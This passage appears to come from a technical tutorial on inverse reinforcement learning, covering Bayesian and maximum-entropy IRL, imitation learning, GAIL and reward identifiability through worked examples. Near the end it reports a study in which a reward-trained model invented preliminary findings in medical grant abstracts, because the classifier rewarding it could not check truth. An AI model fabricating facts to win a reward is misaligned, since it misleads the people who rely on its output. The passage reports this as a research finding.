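Let s and t lie between −1 and 1. The two advantages on the hill add up to 0.04s + 1.03t, so if λ is below 0.04, the algorithm returns s = 1 and t = 1, and we conclude that she likes the slope as much as the summit. If λ is between 0.04 and 1.03, it returns s = 0 and t = 1, and she appears to care only about the summit. For any larger λ, every reward is 0. Her behaviour is also consistent with disliking the slope, but no value of λ gives a reward under which she does. We can infer from her climbing only that s and t lie in the cone, and the margin and the penalty determine which point in it the algorithm returns. Komanduru and Honorio describe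 the preferences for a large margin and small rewards as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution.

### Bayesian IRL

Instead of choosing one reward, we could ask how plausible each one is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before we see any behaviour. They assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and update the prior with Bayes' rule:

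P(R given the actions) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aₜ in state sₜ, given R).

The product is the likelihood, with one factor for each observed action. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the observed behaviour.

Suppose we watch ten climbs from the valley to the summit, all without pause or retreat, and take β = 5. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider only three reward functions and assume at first that they are equally likely.

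| Explanation | s | t | Chance of setting out from the valley | Chance of climbing on from the slope | Posterior after ten climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the slope | −0.8 | 1 | 55% | 99% | 1% |
| Indifferent to the slope | 0 | 1 | 84% | 97% | 43% |
| Enjoys the slope | 1 | 1 | 97% | 86% | 56% |

All three rewards satisfy Ng and Russell's condition, but the posterior almost rules out the first. If she disliked the slope that much, setting out would be worth only 0.04 more to her than staying, so a Boltzmann-rational walker would stay in the valley almost half the time. This conclusion depends on assuming that people often choose the worse option when it is only slightly worse. A walker who never made mistakes would climb every time under all three rewards, so watching her would not change the prior.

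The ten climbs hardly distinguish the other two explanations, so the prior matters a great deal. If we had initially thought that she was a tenth as likely to enjoy the slope as either alternative, we would now be 87% sure that she is indifferent to it. After a hundred climbs, the data would favour enjoyment by about 15 to 1, enough to outweigh this prior, if β = 5 was right.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior to suit the problem. A uniform prior represents ignorance about the rewards. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. They prove that when the demonstrator is optimal and we know the whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. That algorithm's penalty on large rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming beforehand that most rewards are small.

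The most probable reward can be a poor summary when the posterior has several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the average reward if we want a small squared error. They also prove that the best policy for this average has the highest expected value over the whole posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. On the hill, the average gives the slope 0.56, which matches none of our three explanations. We could reasonably use it to act on her behalf, but we would not want to report it as her actual taste.

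With many states we can't list all the reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the posterior. Their algorithm takes small random steps from one reward function to another and solves the forward problem again only when the current policy stops being optimal. They tested it on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated demonstrators who were good but imperfect. Their algorithm came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's, which was designed for optimal behaviour. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduced the computation needed for sampling by working mainly with action values, from which the reward is easy to compute, and extended the approach to continuous states.

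### Maximum-entropy IRL

Another approach assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each trajectory by features, such as the miles driven on each type of road. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f, and we have to find the weights θ. They require the model to have the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories meet this requirement, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the requirement allows. When the dynamics are deterministic, this gives

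P(trajectory) = exp(θ·f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible trajectories. Two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

We can fit the weights by adjusting them in steps that make the demonstrations more probable. The gradient, the direction of steepest increase, is the demonstrator's average feature values minus those the model predicts. If she spends more time at the summit than the model predicts, we raise the weight on the summit.

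Suppose the woman takes ten outings of two hours each, starting in the valley. On seven she reaches the summit, on two she climbs to the slope and turns back, and on one she stays in the valley. The features are hours on the slope and hours at the summit, which average 0.9 and 0.7 per outing. She could also stay in the valley for an hour and then climb to the slope, which makes four possible outings.

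If both weights start at 0, each outing has a probability of 1/4. Three of the four include an hour on the slope and one includes an hour at the summit, so the model's averages are 0.75 and 0.25. The gradient is

(0.9, 0.7) − (0.75, 0.25) = (0.15, 0.45).

With a step size of 1, these become the new weights. The outing to the summit now has a reward of 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6, and its probability rises from 25% to 35%. Each outing with an hour on the slope and an hour in the valley has a probability of 23%, and staying put has 19%. The model's averages are now 0.81 and 0.35, so the next gradient is about (0.09, 0.35).

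If we continue, the weights settle at 0 for the slope and 1.95 for the summit. The weight on the slope rose at first because she was there more often than the model predicted. As the weight on the summit grew, the model came to predict those hours on the slope too, since she can only reach the summit by the slope.

The fit uses only the two averages from her data. Given those averages, 20% of outings must combine one hour on the slope with one in the valley. The principle of maximum entropy divides these outings equally between turning back and setting out late, although she never set out late. The choice of features matters more. If we had left out the summit, the weight on the slope would have been 1.1, and we would have concluded that she enjoys climbing. That model would predict a visit to the summit on only 30% of outings, so we could notice the omission. But when two features always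 occur together, we cannot tell from the predictions that one is missing.

Listing every trajectory quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the end, adding up the weights of all the ways to continue from each state. These sums give the probability of each action, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state. For random dynamics, their formula is an approximation that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour.

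### Mistakes in routes and mistakes in actions

Bayesian IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both use exponentials, but they can make different predictions from the same reward. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, where one has its own road from the start and the other two share a road before splitting. Bayesian IRL assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational at each junction. The two roads out are equally attractive to her, so she takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

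We can get the same result from action-by-action choice by changing what the driver is assumed to maximise. In entropy-regularised IRL, she values some randomness in her own choices as well as reward. The value of a state then becomes

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)),

and she chooses actions with the usual Boltzmann probabilities, but with these values in place of Q*. The junction where two routes remain is worth (log 2)/β more than a road with a single route, which is just enough for her to go that way two times in three.

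On the Pittsburgh taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues described roads and turns with 22 features and tested the models on 7,403 held-out trips. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's distance on 53% of trips, compared with 51% for a model of Boltzmann-rational choice at each junction and 43% for always predicting the fastest route. Most of the improvement came from learning road preferences at all, so the results are only modest evidence about how drivers make mistakes.

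Economists had derived nearly the same formula from different assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with dynamic discrete choice, which economists use to predict the effects of new policies, such as a change in Denmark's car taxes. In these models the person always makes the best choice, but she knows things that the analyst can't see, so her choices appear random to the analyst. If these hidden influences follow the extreme value distribution, her choices have the same probabilities as in entropy-regularised IRL.

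The woman who stayed in the valley on one outing in ten may have done so by mistake or because it was raining. An assistant that took her up the hill every time would correct the mistake in the first case but get her wet in the second. Both explanations lead to the same probabilities, so we cannot tell which is right from any number of outings unless we also record the weather.

Later methods relaxed the assumptions about the reward more than those about choice. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network. The following year, generative adversarial imitation learning adapted the same framework to copying behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) allows the reward and the dynamics to take almost any form but keeps the exponential formula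 for choices.

### How much data is enough

Komanduru and Honorio studied how much data we need when we know the policy but must estimate the dynamics from experience. They proved that, with n states and k actions, on the order of n² log(nk) samples are enough to find a reward that makes the policy optimal under the true dynamics. The constants are so large that, with three states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and favourable values for the remaining quantities, their formula gives about 370 million samples for 95% confidence, though far fewer may be enough. Even with that many samples, the result guarantees only that the reward will be somewhere in the cone, which in the hill example includes both liking and disliking the slope.

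The number of samples needed also grows as the margin shrinks. If some alternative is exactly as good as the observed action under every compatible reward, then the slightest error in the estimated dynamics can make the alternative look better, and no finite number of samples is enough.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a much sharper guarantee for entropy-regularised IRL. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of d known features. They measure how well the fitted policy reproduces the demonstrator's trajectories by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more probable her trajectories are under her own policy than under the fitted one. With n demonstrated trajectories, the part of this divergence due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n,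 so reducing it to a tenth takes ten times as much data. Earlier guarantees for IRL shrank only as 1/√n, so the same reduction took a hundred times as much data.

The squared error in the weights also shrinks as 1/n. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can do better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, even if we already know roughly what the weights are. But each error is scaled here by how strongly the weight affects behaviour, so a large error may count for little if it barely changes what the person does.

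The two kinds of accuracy can differ greatly, as they do in the hill example. For large n, classical statistics gives an average KL divergence of about d/2n, which is 1/n with our two features. After 100 outings it would be about 0.01, so a typical outing would be about 1% less probable under the fitted model than under the true one. The weight on the slope would still have a standard error of about 0.39, a fifth of the weight on the summit, and reducing that error to 0.1 would take 1,500 outings. After the ten outings we watched, the standard error is about 1.2, so the estimate of 0 is compatible with a strong liking or a strong dislike of the slope. Our main evidence about the slope is the comparison with staying in the valley, which she did only once.

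Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bounds still hold if the behavioural model is wrong, but the weights then converge to the best-fitting reward of the assumed form, which need not be the person's own. The bounds for the weights also require that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, which depends on the features. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that without such a restriction, many rewards are compatible with a policy even if we know it exactly. They select one of these rewards by least squares and prove how quickly we can estimate it. This choice is a convention, so more data brings the estimate closer to the selected reward but not necessarily to the true one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that we can rule out some of the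 compatible rewards by observing the same person under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

The fast rates are most informative when there are few features. Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps model has 360 million parameters, more than three for each trip in its training data. A bound proportional to d/n is of little use for a model that large.

Random dynamics are a further difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method still involves solving a convex problem, which standard algorithms can do reliably, but it may need more data than necessary because chance events add noise to the average features. They expect that maximising the probability of the observed actions would avoid this. However, that problem is generally not convex, and nobody knows whether any practical algorithm can achieve the best possible rate, even with a small number of states.

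## Matching someone's actions without recovering their reward

A machine can sometimes do a task as well as the person it learned from without learning what that person wants. The simplest method is behavioural cloning. We record the action the person took in each state, train a model to predict the action from the state, and use its predictions as the policy. This requires no reward, planning or practice.

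### Why small mistakes add up

Suppose the woman on the hill follows a path with 100 stages, each beginning with a choice of direction. A robot learns these choices from recordings of her, and while on her path it chooses wrongly once in a thousand times. But she never left the path, so the recordings don't show how to get back to it. If the robot stays lost after its first mistake, it spends an average of 4.9 of the 100 stages off the path. Doubling the path to 200 stages raises the average to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

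*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. Let ε be the learner's average probability of a mistake in the states that the expert visits, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the probability of making any mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake can add at most T to the total loss, so the learner's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

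Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, is to let the learner act and then ask the expert what she would have done in the states it reached. The learner trains on these answers together with the original recordings. Its shortfall relative to the expert now grows roughly as uTε, where ε measures its mistakes in the states it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the shortfall if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover quickly from any state, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, her advice comes too late and u can be large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the T² growth, even if it can question the expert.

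That worst case allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) make the strongest argument for imitation alone by assuming that the expert follows the same rule throughout the task. They also assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner considers, and that the learner picks the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

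A counting argument shows why this helps when the expert never varies her actions. A candidate that would leave her path on a fraction p of walks matches her on all n recorded walks with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. If we start with a million candidates and record 1,000 walks, we can be 95% sure that every candidate matching all the recordings leaves the path on at most 1.7% of walks. This figure does not depend on the length of the path. Even if a candidate loses all the reward on every walk where it leaves the path, its expected loss grows only in proportion to T.

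Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the candidates, questioning the expert cannot improve on this rate. They accept that cloning is less stable in practice than their theory suggests, and the T² growth can return when the expert acts at random, as people often seem to. Still, a task's length is not enough by itself to rule out cloning.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng compare the learner with the expert by what happens over whole trajectories. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the reward in a state is a weighted sum of known features, written here as w·φ(s). If μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy π,

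μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)],

then the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Now suppose we find a policy whose feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for every w with norm at most 1. The learner's performance is therefore within ε of the expert's whatever the true weights are, so we don't need to find them. The limit on the norm only fixes the scale.

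To find such a policy, the algorithm repeatedly picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. When the margin falls to ε, it stops and mixes the policies to match the expert's feature totals as closely as possible.

We can run it on the woman's ten two-hour outings, in which she averaged 0.9 hours on the slope and 0.7 hours at the summit. Suppose the robot's initial policy is to stay in the valley.

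| Policies so far | Weights with the widest margin (slope, summit) | Best policy for those weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | (0.79, 0.61) | Go to the summit |
| Stay; summit | (0.71, −0.71) | Climb to the slope and turn back |
| Stay; summit; turn back | None puts her ahead of all three | Stop |

The robot's averages equal hers exactly if it goes to the summit on 70% of outings, turns back at the slope on 20% and stays in the valley on 10%. If her true weights are −0.3 for the slope and 0.9 for the summit, her outings and the robot's are each worth 0.36 on average. Yet both guesses gave the slope a positive weight, and the later one implied that she dislikes the summit. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the guessed reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far. The later guess, with weights (0.71, −0.71), does this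 because a robot that always went to the summit would spend more time there than she does.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features but not the number of states. On a simulated 128-by-128 grid, with one feature for each of 64 regions, the algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions.

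Abbeel and Ng also tested their algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policies reproduced every style. For a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, the algorithm gave collisions a slightly positive weight. Most of the weights looked sensible, but Abbeel and Ng stress that their theory gives no guarantees about the weights.

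The guarantee depends on having the right features. Without a feature for rain, a robot could match the woman's hours on the slope and at the summit exactly but make half its climbs on rainy days, when she would have stayed in the valley. If the features approximate the true reward with a small error, the loss in performance is correspondingly small, but leaving out something she cares about a great deal could make the loss large.

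### Matching visits

We could avoid choosing features by giving every state-action pair its own feature. The feature totals are then visitation frequencies ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is Σ ρ(s, a)R(s, a), so two policies with the same visitation frequencies have the same value under every reward function of states and actions.

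Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that entropy-regularised IRL already matches visits in this way. They write the problem in terms of costs, but in terms of rewards it is to find

min over R, max over ρ of H(ρ) + Σ R(s, a)(ρ(s, a) − ρ_E(s, a)),

where ρ_E contains the expert's visits and H(ρ) is the entropy of the learner's choices. For any given reward, the learner picks the visits that maximise this expression. We then adjust the reward to make that maximum as small as possible. As when we fitted the weights on the hill, this means raising the reward for actions the learner takes too rarely and lowering it for those it takes too often. The adjustments stop only when ρ = ρ_E.

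The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraint that the learner's visits equal the expert's visits, ρ_E, and they are adjusted until the constraint holds. If the rewards are unrestricted, inferring a reward and then optimising it returns exactly ρ_E. But we could calculate the expert's policy directly from ρ_E in every state she visited, without inferring a reward, because the probability of an action in a state is its share of the visits there.

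In practice we have only a few recordings, and most combinations of state and action never occur in them. An exact match would forbid the learner from trying those combinations. Ho and Ermon prove that penalising some rewards is equivalent to allowing an approximate match, and the choice of penalty determines how we measure the mismatch. If we allow only rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of norm at most 1, the mismatch is the distance between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrator's, which is the measure Abbeel and Ng used.

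Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's. The learner gets a higher reward for actions that the classifier attributes to the expert, and both keep training. If the learner comes to match the expert perfectly, the best classifier gives every action a one-half probability of being the expert's. The final reward is then the same for every action, as if the expert had no preferences. Because GAIL does not recover the reward function, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not count it as a full inverse reinforcement learning method.

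Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid figure walk, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on the Reacher task. It also required no interaction with the simulator during training, whereas GAIL required about as much as training the expert from the true reward had.

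So if the robot will face the same situations as the woman and only has to do as well as she does, the inferred reward need not be her real one. We would need her real reward to advise her about a new cable car to the summit, since her past outings do not show whether she would miss the climb. We would also need her real reward to build a robot that does better than she does. With weights of −0.3 and 0.9, going to the summit every time would be worth 0.6, compared with her 0.36, but a robot that matches her visits will turn back as often as she does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that surpassing a person in this way requires some account of which of their actions are mistakes.

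### Ninety-nine dull days

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether we have found someone's real reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but if errors about how the work contributes to the goal make its predictions wrong on two days, it is less accurate than the model with the wrong motive.

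The records may not even include day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a website can record a student reading course notes but not the exam or the job it led to. The assumption that the student enjoys reading course notes would then fit the data perfectly.

They raise an objection to their own example. Someone working towards a goal does the work in a particular way, so a model that represents the goal should make more detailed predictions. It would then do better on the log-score, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what happened.

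Which model scores better depends heavily on how much detail we record about her choices. Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day. If we record only whether she worked, the goal model has to give her actual choice a probability of more than about 94.6% each day to score better. But suppose we also record which of four boring tasks she chose, and their order matters for the goal. The enjoyment model can give each task only about 25%, so the goal model would score much better even if it gave the right one just 50%.

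Steinhardt and Evans call the objection reasonable, but reply that similar expectations have failed before. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, so researchers expected language models with tree structures to predict words better than models that only looked at the preceding words. The simpler models did better, perhaps because the tree structure matters only in uncommon sentences. This example shows that a more accurate account of something can give worse predictions, but not how often this happens. If we understand someone's plan only vaguely, the goal model may get wrong the details that should give it an advantage.

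The difference becomes obvious when the situation changes. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the enjoyment model predicts that she will ignore it and carry on with the boring work. An assistant that relied on this model might not mention the shortcut to her.

### Cloning and reward inference in language models

Language models allow a large-scale comparison of the two approaches. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that these models learn by behavioural cloning twice, first by predicting the next word of existing text and then by supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Several recent studies have tested whether inferring a reward from such examples works better than fine-tuning on them.

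Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning on worked solutions with using a reward inferred from the same solutions. Across three models and three sets of questions, the inferred reward gave better results on new questions in seven of the nine combinations. On school mathematics problems, one model got 85.8% right with the inferred reward, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning. But the count of seven uses the best of three versions of the reward for each combination, and the worst version gave that same model only 38.4%. The method also treats the model's own solutions as good when their final answers match the expert's, so some of the improvement may come from checking answers. Fanconi and colleagues report that the inferred reward also transferred to other tasks and models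 in most of the settings they tried.

The amount of data matters too. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, inferred a reward from eight features of an answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness and length. They measured how often another AI model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
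|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Inferred reward | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then inferred reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |

Using eight features probably leaves less to learn from a small sample, but it also misses much of what could be learned from 4,000 good answers. Using both methods gave the best results. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from a language model, GPT-5.1, so the experiment does not test how well either method learns from people.

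Models can also learn from final answers without worked solutions. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model this way, together with a critic that compares its answers with an expert's. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a classifier much as GAIL does, and compare this reward-based training with fine-tuning. On new four-digit multiplications, the reward-trained model was right 94.9% of the time and the fine-tuned model 0.5%. On a puzzle about building arithmetic expressions, the reward-trained model scored 87.8% and the fine-tuned model 44.9%. The fine-tuned model did better at deriving a molecule's formula from a written code for its structure, scoring 94.5% against 81.6%.

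However, only the reward-trained models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward. The results are good evidence that practising with an inferred reward can help a model do a familiar task, but the new questions were of the same kind as the old ones, so the results do not show what the model would do if the task changed.

Bou and colleagues then trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants. Biomedical researchers saw each generated abstract beside a real one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 37% for leading commercial models. The model's later abstracts included preliminary findings that motivated the proposed experiments. It was given only the title of each project, so it must have invented these findings. The classifier rewarded abstracts that resembled real ones and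 could not check whether the findings were true.

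## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Many rewards would fit a person's behaviour equally well even if we knew the dynamics, the discount factor, her exact policy and the right behavioural model. Some of these rewards describe quite different tastes. Limited records, missing features and rough models of choice make her reward even harder to infer.

A woman is either at home (A) or at the office (B). Each hour she can stay or move to the other place, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Her reward for the hour is 1 if she stays at the office, 0.1 if she stays at home, and 0 if she moves. Her best policy is to go to the office and stay there. The value of this policy is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from the office and 9 from home, because she first has to spend an hour travelling.

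### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

The simplest change to her reward is scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. As with the jam maker's weights, this leaves a perfect optimiser's choices unchanged, along with the ranking of all policies. A Boltzmann-rational person would make fewer mistakes if her rewards doubled, so we can recover the scale if we know β. If we don't know β, we can't tell large rewards from a small tendency to err, because her choices depend only on β times the action values. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists this among the limits on what choices can reveal.

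According to the review, adding a constant to every reward can also change which choice is best, though not if the process never ends or always lasts the same number of steps. For example, subtracting 5 from every reward in the commuter's table makes the direct train the better choice. Its total falls from −36 to −41, while the total for the two-train route, which has two steps, falls from −33 to −42.5.

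Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The woman now gains the discounted potential of the state she enters and loses the potential of the state she leaves. If she passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra terms add up to

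[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) are left, and discounting shrinks the second of these to nothing as T grows. So every policy loses exactly Φ(s₀), which depends on where she starts and not on anything she does. The differences between policies are unchanged, and so is their ranking. (In a journey that ends, the last term does not vanish, so the destination must have a potential of 0.)

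Let the office have a potential of 10 and home a potential of 0.

| Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Move to the office | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the office | 1 | 0 |
| Move home | 0 | −10 |

If we took the shaped reward as a description of her tastes, we would conclude that she loves travelling to work, gets nothing from being there and hates going home. Yet every policy ranks as it did before:

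| Policy | Value from home, true | Value from home, shaped | Value from the office, true | Value from the office, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the office and stay | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay wherever she is | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Go home and stay | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −9.1 |
| Keep moving | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The values from home are the same under both rewards, and the values from the office all fall by 10.

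When an action can lead to more than one state, we can also change the rewards for arriving in particular next states without changing behaviour, as long as the average reward of each action stays the same. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. The commuter's first train cost her 15 whether or not she caught the connection. Suppose it instead costs 10 when she catches it and 35 when she misses it. She misses it one time in five, so the average is still 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 15, and she makes the same choices. With the original costs, she minds only the delay from a missed connection. With the new ones, she also hates the experience of missing it. If a transition never happens, we can give it any reward without affecting her behaviour.

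### What a policy reveals under entropy regularisation

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards are compatible with a policy when the person is entropy-regularised, meaning that she values some randomness in her choices as well as reward. Her probability of taking action a in state s is then exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]). Taking logarithms gives Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s). But Q is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

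R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is averaged over the possible next states. We know the first term from her policy. The other two depend on V, which we never observe.

Their theorem is that any function v of the state can take the place of V. Each v gives exactly one reward, and this reward produces the observed policy with v as its value function. To see why, substitute the reward into the definition of Q. We get Q(s, a) = v(s) + (1/β) log π(a|s), and therefore

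(1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a)) = v(s) + (1/β) log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and that equation has only one solution. Her policy fixes her reward up to an arbitrary function of state, and the different choices of v are related by potential shaping.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns. In our example, there are four rewards and two observed probabilities, which leaves two unknowns.

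If β = 1, the woman leaves home for the office 63% of the time and stays at the office 84% of the time. Setting v to 0 everywhere gives rewards of −1.00 for staying at home, −0.46 for moving to the office, −0.18 for staying there and −1.82 for moving home, which are the logarithms of her probabilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that the logarithm of the policy is always one of the compatible rewards. We could clone her behaviour, take logarithms and present the result as her reward without learning anything more about her. Someone with this reward would never need to look ahead, since both places have the same value. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator of this kind.

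Economists had reached the same result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have since extended results of this kind to problems with infinitely many states and actions. To get a single reward, we have to adopt a convention or restrict the form of the reward.

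One natural-looking convention sets the reward for staying put to 0 in both places. Moving to the office then earns 8 and moving home earns −9.1. This reward is unique, but it leaves out that the woman goes to the office because she likes being there.

Her choices can at least show that a restriction is false. Suppose her reward depends only on where she is, not on whether she stays or moves. The immediate reward is then the same for both actions, so only the difference in value between the two places can affect her choice, and she would choose the office equally often from either place. She actually chooses it 63% of the time from home and 84% from the office, so no reward of this form fits.

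A deadline can also help. Suppose she has a known number of hours, her reward stays the same throughout, and nothing after the deadline matters to her. In the last hour she has no future to consider. With her true reward she would stay at home 52% of the time, because staying is worth only 0.1 more than moving. With the shaped reward she would set out for the office almost every time. We can therefore use her choices in the last hour to infer the difference in reward between the two actions in each place. From her choices in the hour before, we can infer how much better it is to start the last hour at the office than at home, which connects the two pairs of rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that a long enough series of such choices fixes the reward up to a constant, if the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states. We also have to know what the end is worth to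 her, because a woman who wanted to finish the day at the office for some other reason would set out in the last hour too.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether we need to resolve the ambiguity depends on what we want to use the reward for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare sources of data and uses of a reward by identifying which changes to the reward leave each unaffected. The ambiguity does no harm if every change that leaves the data unaffected also leaves the intended use unaffected.

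Skalse and Abate apply this idea to three behavioural models and two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies the same way. They prove that two rewards rank policies the same way in a particular environment exactly when we can turn one into the other by scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

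| How the person chooses | Changes her policy cannot reveal | Same optimal policies | Same order of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy-regularised | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Always optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Usually not |

We can learn more from someone who makes mistakes than from a perfect optimiser. If people make mistakes that lose more reward less often, we can infer how much reward a mistake loses from how often they make it. Suppose staying at home were worth −0.1 to the woman instead of 0.1. If she always chose optimally, she would go to the office and stay there in either case. If she were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she would stay at home 31% of the time with the true reward and 27% of the time with the altered one, so we could tell the two rewards apart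 given enough data.

The altered reward does change the order of the worse policies. The value of staying at home for good falls from 1 to −1, while the value of moving back and forth for ever stays at 0. This doesn't affect a robot that finds the best policy, but a robot that has to choose between these two poor ones would move back and forth, even though staying at home is better under the original reward.

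The cone of rewards compatible with an optimal policy is very large. We can pick any value ψ(s) for each state, then give each optimal action a reward for which

E[R(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] = ψ(s).

Every other action can have any reward that makes the left-hand side smaller. Skalse and Abate prove that this freedom leaves the order of policies uncertain in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, though particular policies can be more informative. For instance, if a person's policy shows that she regards all actions as equally good, we know that all policies have the same value.

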